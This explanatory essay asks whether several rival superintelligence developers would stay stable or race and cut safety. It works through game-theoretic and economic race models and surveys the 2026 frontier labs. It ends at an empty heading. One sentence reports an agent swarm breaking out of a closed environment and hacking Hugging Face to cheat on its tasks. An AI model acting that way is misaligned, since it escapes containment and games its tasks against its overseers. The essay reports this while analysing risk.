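# Whether superintelligence spread among many rivals is stable or leads to reckless races

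## What it means to spread superintelligence among rivals

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans in practically every intellectual task. Nobody has built it yet, but a handful of American companies and a larger number of Chinese ones are developing ever stronger AI in parallel. If more than one of them succeeds, there may be no single company or state strong enough to dominate the rest. Some people find that reassuring because power would stay divided. Others expect the rivals to hurry, spend less on safety and cause a disaster on the way. The argument goes back to the early 2000s, and much of it comes from people using the same few words to mean different things.

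### The basic terms

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. It could run on one computer, a network of computers or other hardware. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community, although they can do things no individual could. He argued that they are not intellects and that in many fields they perform much worse than one human brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Without this exclusion, one could argue that large companies have always been rival superintelligences, and that their record settles whether such rivalry is stable or leads to reckless races.

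A singleton is a single decision-making authority at the highest level, able to prevent any rival from arising. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) uses the term broadly, to include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, and even a moral code that spreads to everyone because its followers favour one another. A singleton may contain any number of independent agents with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races.

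A multipolar outcome is a world in which several actors hold superintelligent AI of roughly comparable power. *Multipolar Scenarios*, an AI Alignment Forum entry by Raemon and Dakara, defines the term more loosely, requiring only that no single AI or agent takes over the world. That definition would include a world where one actor is far more powerful than the others but has not taken over.

Both terms refer to the number of parties making decisions, however many machines each one runs. A company with a million copies of one model is one actor. Rivals that each owned their own AI would also form a singleton, by Bostrom's definition, if they signed a treaty enforced so well that none of them could break it or build up a challenger to it.

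A race among many rivals could still end with one winner if somebody gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose their will on everyone else. Bostrom set out the idea in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, opened an online discussion of the chapter, in which one participant proposed the United States just after the Manhattan Project as an example, arguing that with a few atomic bombs, the means to make more and no scruples, it could have dominated the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing a very large part of its territory, army and factories in 1941 and 1942, so the loss of a few cities would not have crippled it. By one estimate in the discussion, a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. A critic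 thought this far too strict, since overmatching the world's main armies might be enough. The participants settled neither question, but a monopoly on a powerful technology is clearly not automatically decisive, because a lot depends on what its holder can do before the others catch up.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems that then do the same, might turn a leader's advantage of months into an enormous one. *AGI and World Government*, from the research organisation Forethought, considers such a case, in which the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) uses sabotage, persuasion or force to stop everyone else from reaching superintelligence. How likely this is depends on how fast AI improves and how much of the improvement stays with one developer. If every developer speeds up together,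 the leader may remain only a few months ahead.

### The race and the coexistence that follows

Debates about rival superintelligences often treat the race and the coexistence that follows as one period, though they call for different evidence. During the race, nobody has superintelligence yet. People run the companies, and the danger is that they skip precautions to get there first. Coexistence begins once several actors have superintelligence. The dangers then are that these actors may harm one another and that people may no longer direct any of them.

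The race to build superintelligence can go well and the period after it badly, or the reverse. Three developers could agree to test every model thoroughly, keep the agreement, and all build systems that do what their owners want, yet they could still be at war a year later with weapons that nobody had before. Conversely, easy defence and profitable trade might have kept a balance among superintelligent powers calm for centuries, but that balance never forms if one developer loses control of a half-tested system during the race.

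The race to superintelligence and the period after it affect each other. A developer who thinks the winner takes everything has a strong reason to race, while one who expects to share the world with near-equals may lose only some customers by arriving six months late. A close finish also makes coexistence more likely, since nobody has time to build a decisive lead. But in a close race, a developer that stops for a month of tests can lose its place, so the conditions that favour coexistence may well also make the race dangerous.

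### What "stable" can mean

People who call a multipolar world stable may mean that the number of powers stays the same, with none dropping out or absorbing the others, that the powers do not fight, or that safety standards hold, with each developer testing and guarding its systems as carefully as it did at the start.

Four companies could remain equally strong for ten years and never attack each other, while the chance of an accident rose every year. This would happen if each year one of them dropped a safety test to save a few weeks and the other three followed. Bostrom noted something similar about arms races, which are costly even when they don't lead to war.

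A world can be stable in any of these senses and still be terrible. Bostrom thought that a singleton might last forever once surveillance and other security technologies let it stop every internal challenger, which would be good only if the singleton itself were good.

### Why some want many projects and others few

Those who want many projects mostly fear concentrated power. When one state goes bad in a world of many, others can overtake it, intervene, take in its emigrants or set a better example. Bostrom warned that none of this would work against a bad singleton, a single power governing the whole world, because no other state would be independent of it. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) raises a similar worry about merging the Western developers. A lone project would have no Western competitor with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct,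 which would make it easier for insiders to give the AI secret loyalties. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems to the public. Rules could supply some of the missing checks, but a project can drop a rule more easily than it can ignore a rival. Forethought's best guess was that a merger would do more harm than good, though it called the question very unclear. Having many projects also provides redundancy. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) points out that China's industry is dispersed enough for one or two companies to fail badly without removing the country from the frontier. Gul presents this as a competitive strength, but it has a drawback for safety, because such an industry is also hard to stop on purpose.

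Those who want few projects point to races, misuse and accidents. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), which takes no side on whether one company or several would be better, notes that if one company holds back a profitable product because it would harm society, another may sell it instead. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes a similar case from early 2026. The US Defense Department cut its use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, after a dispute over safety limits, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. OpenAI said that it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, while critics thought its agreement left broad room for military use, so the episode is better evidence that companies replace one another than that standards fell. More projects may also increase the risk of misuse by giving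 thieves more sets of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to copy, although Forethought expects that a single large project would attract more serious attacks. Each additional company that trains AI agents is also another place where accidents can happen. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI lost control of a swarm of agents that broke out of a closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in order to cheat on their tasks. Connor Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* counts the incident among the causes of that autumn's alarm.

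### The prisoner's dilemma and the hazard rate

Game theory makes the worry about races more precise. Racing means developing at or near full speed because a rival might arrive first. Pacing means deliberately developing more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up. Two companies, A and B, each choose to race or pace without knowing the other's choice. The numbers rank each company's results from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with A's first.

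| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pacing and 2 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both paced. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. The only one in this table is for both to race, since a company that paced alone would fall from 2 to 1. Game theorists call this kind of game a prisoner's dilemma.

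In September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all publicly supported slower AI development within a day or so of each other. Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the companies saw their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which none would slow down without some assurance that the others would not take advantage.

But this result depends on the numbers in the table. If a race would probably end in catastrophe for both companies, the 2s should be 0s, and A's best response to a racing B is then to pace. The table also has each company choose only once, without seeing the other's choice, whereas real companies choose again every month and can see some of what their rivals do. Much of the dispute about racing is over which payoffs and rules match the developers' actual situation.

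A ranking of outcomes does not tell anyone how likely a disaster is. For that one needs the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a disaster occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. Suppose it stands at 1 percent a month. The chance of getting through one month is 0.99, and the chance of getting through twelve in a row is

0.99¹² ≈ 0.886,

which leaves a chance of about 11 percent that disaster strikes within the year. (Adding up twelve single percents would give 12, slightly too much, because the later months count only if the earlier ones went well.)

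By the same arithmetic, slowing down helps only if it cuts the hazard by a larger factor than it lengthens the dangerous period. Halving the hazard to 0.5 percent a month but doubling the period to two years leaves the chance of disaster at about 11 percent. Coexistence is harder to make safe than the race because it has no end point. A hazard that stayed at 1 percent a month would bring the chance of disaster to about 70 percent within ten years, so a world of several superintelligences is safe in the long run only if its hazard keeps falling towards zero.

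### Who is competing in December 2026

The race to build superintelligence is still under way. Gul describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building models. China has far more competitors. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are well known abroad, but Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and many others also maintain model families. Some developers come from other industries. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a model in June 2026 that it had trained entirely on Chinese chips, and by the end of the month it ranked in the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Gul doubts that one Chinese company will ever beat the American leaders on every measure and expects different companies to pull ahead in different skills, as ByteDance has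 in video. If that is right, it will be hard to judge from any single ranking whether rivals have "comparable power".

Chinese developers are some months behind American ones in general ability. The research group Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its capability index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have lagged the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. So a few months after the first company reaches a given level, control of a model that strong may spread from a handful of people to anyone with enough hardware.

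These comparisons rest largely on models that the public can use, and the leading American companies have stronger ones. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Even these models do not yet far surpass people in virtually every field, so they fall short of superintelligence. Holding models back is partly routine. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described an internal model that Anthropic's staff were using heavily for coding and generating data, and the company replied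 that it regularly trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release.

The real gap between leaders and followers may therefore be more than seven months, or less if Chinese developers also keep their best models to themselves. Rivals have to guess, and a company that guesses wrong may race to close a lead that does not exist. Mills reports that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. If the companies did so, far fewer companies would have the strongest AI than the long list of developers suggests.

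## Why a competitor cuts safety to arrive first

A careful, well-informed developer may still cut safety to win a race. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled teams that all want to avoid a disaster and know exactly how much risk they are taking, yet still choose to take a great deal of it. *AI & Society* published the model in 2016, and many later models of AI races build on it.

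### Capability, safety and enmity

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which stands for its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

score = c − s,

and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' precautions make no difference to the danger, because only the winner gets to switch on its AI.

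A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team's payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity, the loss from a rival's safe victory. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who wins. At 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad for it as a disaster. Even two companies on excellent terms have high enmity in this sense if whichever comes second will go bankrupt.

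### How much safety a lead can buy

Suppose that everyone knows everyone else's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap Δ. The leader would like to take every precaution, but each one gives the runner-up an opening. To overtake, the runner-up has to set its own safety lower than the leader's by slightly more than Δ. If the leader's safety is s, the runner-up would then win with a safety of about s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. By letting the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. So it stays behind as long as

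s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which is the same as s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can therefore sustain a safety level of at most Δ/e, or total safety if the gap is at least e. Armstrong and colleagues give this result for the case where capabilities are public.

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75 percent. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, the runner-up could win with a safety just under 0.3. Winning would be worth almost 0.3 to the runner-up and staying behind only 0.1, so it would overtake. When the leader's safety is 0.25, both options are worth 0.05 to the runner-up, so it has no reason to overtake. Halving the enmity or doubling the gap would double the leader's safety to 0.5. If the two teams are equally capable, the gap is zero, so they take no precautions and disaster is certain.

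The leader wins in all these examples with a gap, but the possibility of the runner-up overtaking is enough to make both much worse off. The leader gets 0.25 and the runner-up 0.05, instead of the 1 and 0.2 they would get if both took full precautions. Starting from full precautions on both sides, only the runner-up could gain by cutting its own, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma either player could gain by defecting.

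### Why knowing more can be dangerous

The size of the gap depends partly on chance, so Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum µ, with all values equally likely. When µ is high, capability mostly decides the race, and skimping on precautions gains a team little. They then compared three states of knowledge.

With no information, teams do not know even their own capability. The authors thought this was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. All n teams then choose the same safety level, s. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth es more to it than losing. The cut also lowers its expected payoff by ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happens with probability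 1/n. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), again capped at 1.

With private information, each team knows only its own capability x and chooses a safety of x/(en − e + 1), up to 1. Strong teams can relax because they are probably ahead, while weak ones gamble. With public information, the leader's safety is Δ/e, as before. For two teams with an enmity of 0.8, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

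| Maximum capability µ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 81% | 79% |
| 1 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
| 2 | 0% | 27% | 35% |
| 4 | 0% | 7% | 19% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Public knowledge is worse than private knowledge in the lower two rows because it is dangerous whenever the top two teams are close, however strong they are. With private knowledge, a strong team doesn't find out that a rival is right behind it, so a winner is reckless only if it is weak, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too. As µ rises, the chance that every team is weak falls much faster than the chance that the top two are close.

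The order is reversed in the upper two rows. Nearly every team is weak enough to gamble when it knows only its own capability, and public knowledge at least lets a team with a clear lead take more care. The paper's abstract states without qualification that danger rises the more teams know about each other, but the body says public information can be safer than private information when µ and enmity are low.

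Adding teams usually makes things worse. With public information, the average gap between the top two of n teams is µ/(n + 1), which is a third of µ with two teams and a sixth with five. At µ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 38 to 75 percent with no information, from 63 to 80 percent with private information and from 59 to 79 percent with public information. The exception is when teams have private information and capability matters a great deal. At µ = 8, five teams are safer than two (a risk of 0.7 percent against 1.7) because the best of five is less likely to be weak. Later models, such as the one in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), also make the value of winning depend on the number of firms.

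### What luck changes

In the original model the highest score wins for certain, so the tiniest cut in safety can decide a close race. Real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, therefore gave the state that is behind some chance of winning. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

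exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)],

where m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning, and at m = 50 more than 99 percent. As m grows without limit, the public-information result becomes the Δ/e of Armstrong and colleagues.

Luck matters most in a close race. When two equally capable states take equal precautions, and one cuts its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Each unit of probability gained is worth es, and the cut lowers expected safety by ε/2. The gain and loss balance at s = 2/(me), capped at 1. With an enmity e of 0.8, equal rivals choose a safety of 0.25 when m is 10, 0.5 when it is 5, and 1 when it is 2.5 or less. Without luck, they would take no precautions.

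The main simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues corrects the original claim about information. With µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the race is more dangerous when states know everyone's capability than when each knows only its own, but only if decisiveness is above about 6. At that level, a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65 percent chance of winning. Below it, openness reduces the risk because it stops states from gambling in the mistaken belief that they are behind. The other half of the original claim still holds, since states that do not know even their own capability are at least as safe as those that do.

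The history of the atomic bomb is consistent with the point about decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the American and British governments were confident that a bomb could be built soon. Spending rose sharply, and the United States went ahead with the first test even though Edward Teller and others still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, which calculations had shown to be improbable.

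The authors' example of private information is the missile race. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted without proof that his country was mass-producing missiles, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. But building more missiles is not the same as skimping on precautions, and these cases are weak evidence for the model because the authors chose them to illustrate it.

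It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against hype about imminent human-level AI, citing experts who thought it was decades away. That forecast now looks wrong. If developers can now predict fairly well how their systems will improve with more computing power, the race is more decisive than it looked then, and openness about capabilities may be more dangerous.

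Warning others of danger can also reveal a developer's progress. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The announcement alerted defenders that they had to patch their systems, but it also showed competitors how good the model was. Public records do not show whether OpenAI changed its plans in response (Ding, 2026, *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*). In a clearer case, OpenAI itself reported that it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

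In Ding's model, the labs with the most valuable leads withhold warnings most often, because they lose the most if a rival speeds up. Paying labs to issue warnings produces more of them, but over a wide range it also makes each warning more likely to prompt a rival to speed up. Warnings still reduce the overall risk of an accident if preventing accidents is a lab's only reward for issuing them.

### What if the assumptions are wrong?

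Armstrong and colleagues assume that every precaution slows a team down. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) calls the extra cost of a safe system over an equivalent unsafe one the safety tax. If each unit of safety lowered a team's score by only half a unit, the leader in the running example could adopt a safety of 0.5 instead of 0.25 without falling behind. At a quarter of a unit, it could adopt total safety. If precautions made the product better, no team would have a reason to skimp on them.

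However, developers may use the savings to build something riskier. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a related model in which firms respond to a safety breakthrough by increasing performance, sometimes enough to cancel the whole benefit. Small breakthroughs help most when firms care little about safety. Such firms may already be building the most powerful systems they practically can, so they cannot increase performance further.

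The teams also choose their safety levels only once, all at the same time. If the runner-up could instead commit first to full precautions, publicly and irrevocably, the leader could take full precautions too and still win. This would raise the runner-up's payoff from 0.05 to 0.2 and the leader's from 0.25 to 1. A promise that the runner-up could quietly break would not have this effect. The finding that a bigger lead is safer can also reverse when the race unfolds over time. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in a dynamic model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a larger gap increases the risk when enmity is high. Other models, in which rivals can respond to each other's restraint, give more hopeful results.

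*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release a system immediately or test it first. A firm that releases early wins a larger share of the market, and it can withdraw the system if it turns out to be unsafe. Firms sometimes rush, as in the original model. In other cases they wait for the rival to find out whether the technology is safe, and if the danger is high enough, neither releases early. Much of this depends on being able to withdraw the system, which might be impossible with a superintelligence that had escaped human control.

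The winner need not take everything, and any enmity below 1 already leaves the losers something. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies an agreement under which the winner gives part of its profits to good causes. If the winner pledges half, and the firms think money going to those causes is only 20 percent as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls from 0.8 to about 0.44 and the leader's safety rises from 0.25 to 0.45. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.405 even though it gives away half the prize, because it is much more likely to have a prize at all. The runner-up's rises from 0.05 to 0.225. Enforcement is the weak point, since a firm that had just won such a race might be powerful enough to ignore the contract.

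The last assumption is that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. If the team that caused one kept a tenth of the prize while the others got nothing, the runner-up would take more risks and the leader's safety would fall from 0.25 to 0.2. States may also differ in how much they fear a disaster, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a state cuts its own safety when it faces a less fearful rival. They suggest that autocracies may be less fearful, but they infer this from how democracies treat casualties in war.

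In the original model, teams cut safety even though a disaster leaves the winner with nothing. Racing can therefore be in a team's interest, although some people think it makes no sense even selfishly, because an unsafe AI is worthless to its owner. *AI as a Trojan horse race*, on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, compares developers to cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether treasure or enemy agents are inside. In the running example, a runner-up that overtook would have a 95 percent chance of causing a disaster, but it would be no worse off for trying, because losing is worth only 0.05 to it.

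The incentive to cut safety therefore depends on how much worse a disaster is than a rival's safe victory. Suppose a disaster is worth −3 instead of 0, while winning is still worth 1 and a rival's victory 0.2. Losing to the rival is then 0.8 worse than winning, and a disaster is 4 worse, so enmity, the ratio of the two, is only 0.2 and the leader can choose total safety. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, similarly find that states may pause out of self-interest if they think losing control of a superintelligence would be bad enough.

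A team that is behind can also cause a disaster while testing its own system. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this makes the race more dangerous, because some of the benefit of each state's precautions then goes to a rival. If the winner and loser contribute equally to the danger, enmity is 0.8, and no state knows its own capability, states take 40 percent fewer precautions than if only the winner contributed. In their model, however, states cannot stay out of the race. In *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a philosophy teacher considers developers who can decline to build. If a loser's AI can also cause a disaster and the chance of one is high enough, each developer does better by pausing, whatever its rival does.

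## How the number of competitors changes the danger

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, adding teams usually makes a race more dangerous because it narrows the gap between the leader and the runner-up. Two economic models from 2026 suggest that crowding would be dangerous even if the gap stayed the same. In one, a crowded industry spends a larger share of its resources on speed. In the other, with more labs, each bears a smaller share of the danger it creates and has more rivals to take a prize from.

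### Why firms race for something they expect to harm them

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms that each divide limited resources, such as computing power, between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety work delays its AGI but makes it less likely to cause a catastrophe. When more firms split the same total resources, each devotes a larger fraction of its share to speed. One reason is that a firm's safety work only helps if that firm wins, which is less likely when it has more rivals. The industry then reaches AGI sooner, and that AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

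The model also has a critical market size, below which firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, they expect to lose but race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda explains that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it joins the race, so it may as well try to win (University of Chicago Harris School, 2026).

Suppose, for illustration, that a safe win is worth 1 to a firm, a rival's safe win is worth 0, a catastrophe is worth −10 to every firm, and the first firm to build AGI has a 20 percent chance of causing one. Winning is then worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, and losing is worth −2. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, which is worth 0, but a firm that expects its rivals to build it would rather win. If a catastrophe were worth −100 instead, winning would be worth −19.2 and losing −20, so winning would still be better by 0.8. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*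 (2025) similarly concludes that the shared loss cancels out of each player's decision about when to deploy AGI, so its size deters nobody. The loss no longer cancels out if a firm can make a catastrophe less likely by holding back.

Bueno de Mesquita thinks the model helps explain why some AI executives call for regulation while spending billions on development. A rule that binds every firm would relieve their own of the pressure to sacrifice safety, so they may want one even if they aren't acting out of public spirit.

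More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical size. In an industry with few firms, extra computing power can make AGI safer because firms put some of it into safety, so a tax or cap on computing power could backfire. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. In the model, a public project that puts safety before speed can also help in some circumstances, because private firms respond by becoming more careful. These conclusions depend on whether the real industry is above or below the critical size, which theory alone cannot establish.

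### What a month of delay costs a lab

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger for a competing lab to accept it. The model covers takeoff, defined as the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable, and keeps to that share throughout. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

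The danger is that a misaligned AI escapes control. Part of the risk comes from using powerful systems, and part from training stronger ones whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge builds up over time, and a year's worth cuts the hazard at every later stage by about 64 percent. A slower lab knows more when it reaches each stage, but it is exposed to the hazard there for longer. With Gan's numbers, the extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, so delay makes the world safer.

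A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain. If there is none, every lab keeps a business worth B, and one lab also wins a commercial prize worth Π. The condition for slowing down uses five quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value with three racing labs |
|---|---|---|
| N | The number of labs | 3 |
| r | The discount rate, which is the fraction of its value that a reward loses by coming a month later | 0.25% a month |
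| κ | How strongly the contest rewards speed; each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ | 0.075 a month |
| π | The prize as a share of everything the labs stand to gain, Π/(Π + NB) | 0.5 |
| V | The hazard that one more month of delay removes, if all labs delay | 8.3% a month |

At this value of κ, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance of the prize, so arriving first helps a lot but doesn't guarantee the prize. V is the hazard summed over the takeoff period. A value of 1 percent means that one more month of delay lowers this total by 0.01.

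Suppose one lab delays by a month and the others do not. Its systems produce only one Nth of the industry's hazard, so the delay removes V/N. The lab loses r because its reward comes later, and κ(N − 1)π/N because its rivals become more likely to win the prize. It accepts the delay if

V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N,

or, multiplying both sides by N, if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

For three labs, Nr is 0.75 percent and κ(N − 1)π is 7.5 percent, so a racing lab will delay only if V is at least 8.3 percent a month. Under a common rule, all three delay together. This removes the full V, and the only loss is r, because no lab gains ground on another and one of them still wins the prize. The labs would then accept any month of delay that removed at least 0.25 percent, while a racing lab requires 33 times as much.

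### Two, three and four labs

Adding a lab raises the bar in two ways. Each lab bears a smaller fraction of the hazard it creates, and it has one more rival from which a head start can take the prize. If the prize stays three times as large as each lab's business, Gan's model gives these results:

| | Hazard a month of delay must remove | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
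|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The fourth lab adds less risk than the third only because the labs run out of computing power to divert. Once they put 95 percent of it into capability research and 5 percent into safety, they have none left for customers. In the model, the takeoff period varies much less than the research share because computing power doubles every six months, so a lab that moves slowly has far more of it later. Halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 months to about 22.

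The advantage of a head start matters about as much as the number of labs. If that advantage were halved, perhaps because customers switched easily to whichever model was best, three labs would take 29 months and run a 49 percent risk, slightly lower than the risk with two labs in the original contest.

A common rule that stretched the takeoff period from 18 months to almost six years would be hard to sustain politically. Gan also calculates the best rule that delays the end of that period by no more than a year. Under that rule, the labs put 7.7 percent of their computing power into capability research, and the risk is 47 percent. A rule much weaker than the ideal one could therefore still remove more than a third of the danger.

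More safety research helps much less if labs remain free to choose their speed. When every lab has to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5, the labs respond by putting all the rest into capability research, and the risk falls only from 75 to 54 percent. With a common rule on speed as well, it would fall to 4 percent. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that covers safety audits but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

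### How far to trust the numbers

The model's inputs are unmeasured assumptions about a scenario. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose κ to produce that result. The model therefore shows what else would have to be true if labs ran an 18-month race in such a dangerous world, and how much a common rule would then change. It does not predict such a race or explain from observed behaviour why labs demand 8.3 percent.

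If the risk at full speed were 25 percent instead of 75, three racing labs would accept a month of delay that cut the risk by as little as 1.7 percent. That threshold is about seven times as high as it would be under a common rule. The rule would still remove most of the danger, lowering the risk to about 4 percent, but its benefit would shrink from 69 percentage points to 21.

If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, however, no value of κ produces the assumed race. Labs would then go faster than assumed even without a prize, because each bears so little of a small danger. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, but those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous. The fit also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. A shorter period concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so getting through it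 quickly has its own safety benefit.

The model leaves out the money labs earn from customers along the way. It also assumes each lab keeps the same research share for the entire period, so a lab cannot speed up when a rival is catching up or slow down when it pulls ahead.

The share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on which change is made first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 percent to 12 percent and achieves 91 percent of the improvement that a common rule would. If Gan instead first makes each lab take full account of the hazard its own research creates, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 percent of the total improvement. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest accounts for 65 percent of the improvement.

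The order in which the two causes are removed matters because their effects multiply. When one of three labs ignores two thirds of the hazard it creates, it gives its gains from speed, including a better chance at the prize, three times as much weight relative to that hazard. In the 25 percent case, removing the contest accounts for 69 percent of the improvement if done first and 20 percent if done second, an average of 44. The commercial prize is therefore not always the main problem. Neither cause alone produces a race close to the assumed one. In the more dangerous case, labs would spend 0.33 percent of their computing power on capability research without the contest, and 3.1 percent if the contest remained but they took full account of their own hazard.

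### When one lab holds back

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to moving more cautiously can lead its rivals to slow down too, which may leave all of them better off. Gan's results are less encouraging. If one of three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent, the share it would have under a common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about 27 percent of the reduction that would follow if all three labs were bound by the same limit. Milder restraint by one lab also achieves only about that fraction of what a common rule of the same strictness would.

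Rivals may even speed up. When a lab slows slightly, its competitors' chances of winning rise. If the prize is large, a rival that now expects to win it has relatively less to gain from improving its odds further, so it slows. If the prize is small, what matters more is that the contest has come closer to a duel, in which a head start gains more. Near the point where all labs go at the same speed, Gan finds that rivals slow down only if

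Π/B > N(N − 2).

With two labs, if one slows down slightly, the other does too, whatever the size of the prize. With three labs, this happens only if the prize is worth more than three times each lab's own business, and with four, more than eight times. Gan's main case has three labs and a prize worth exactly three times each lab's business, so rivals do not react to a slight slowdown. A company's example is therefore most likely to spread in an industry with very few companies and a very large prize. A mere promise by all labs to go slowly would not hold, since each would gain by breaking it.

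### If every lab published everything

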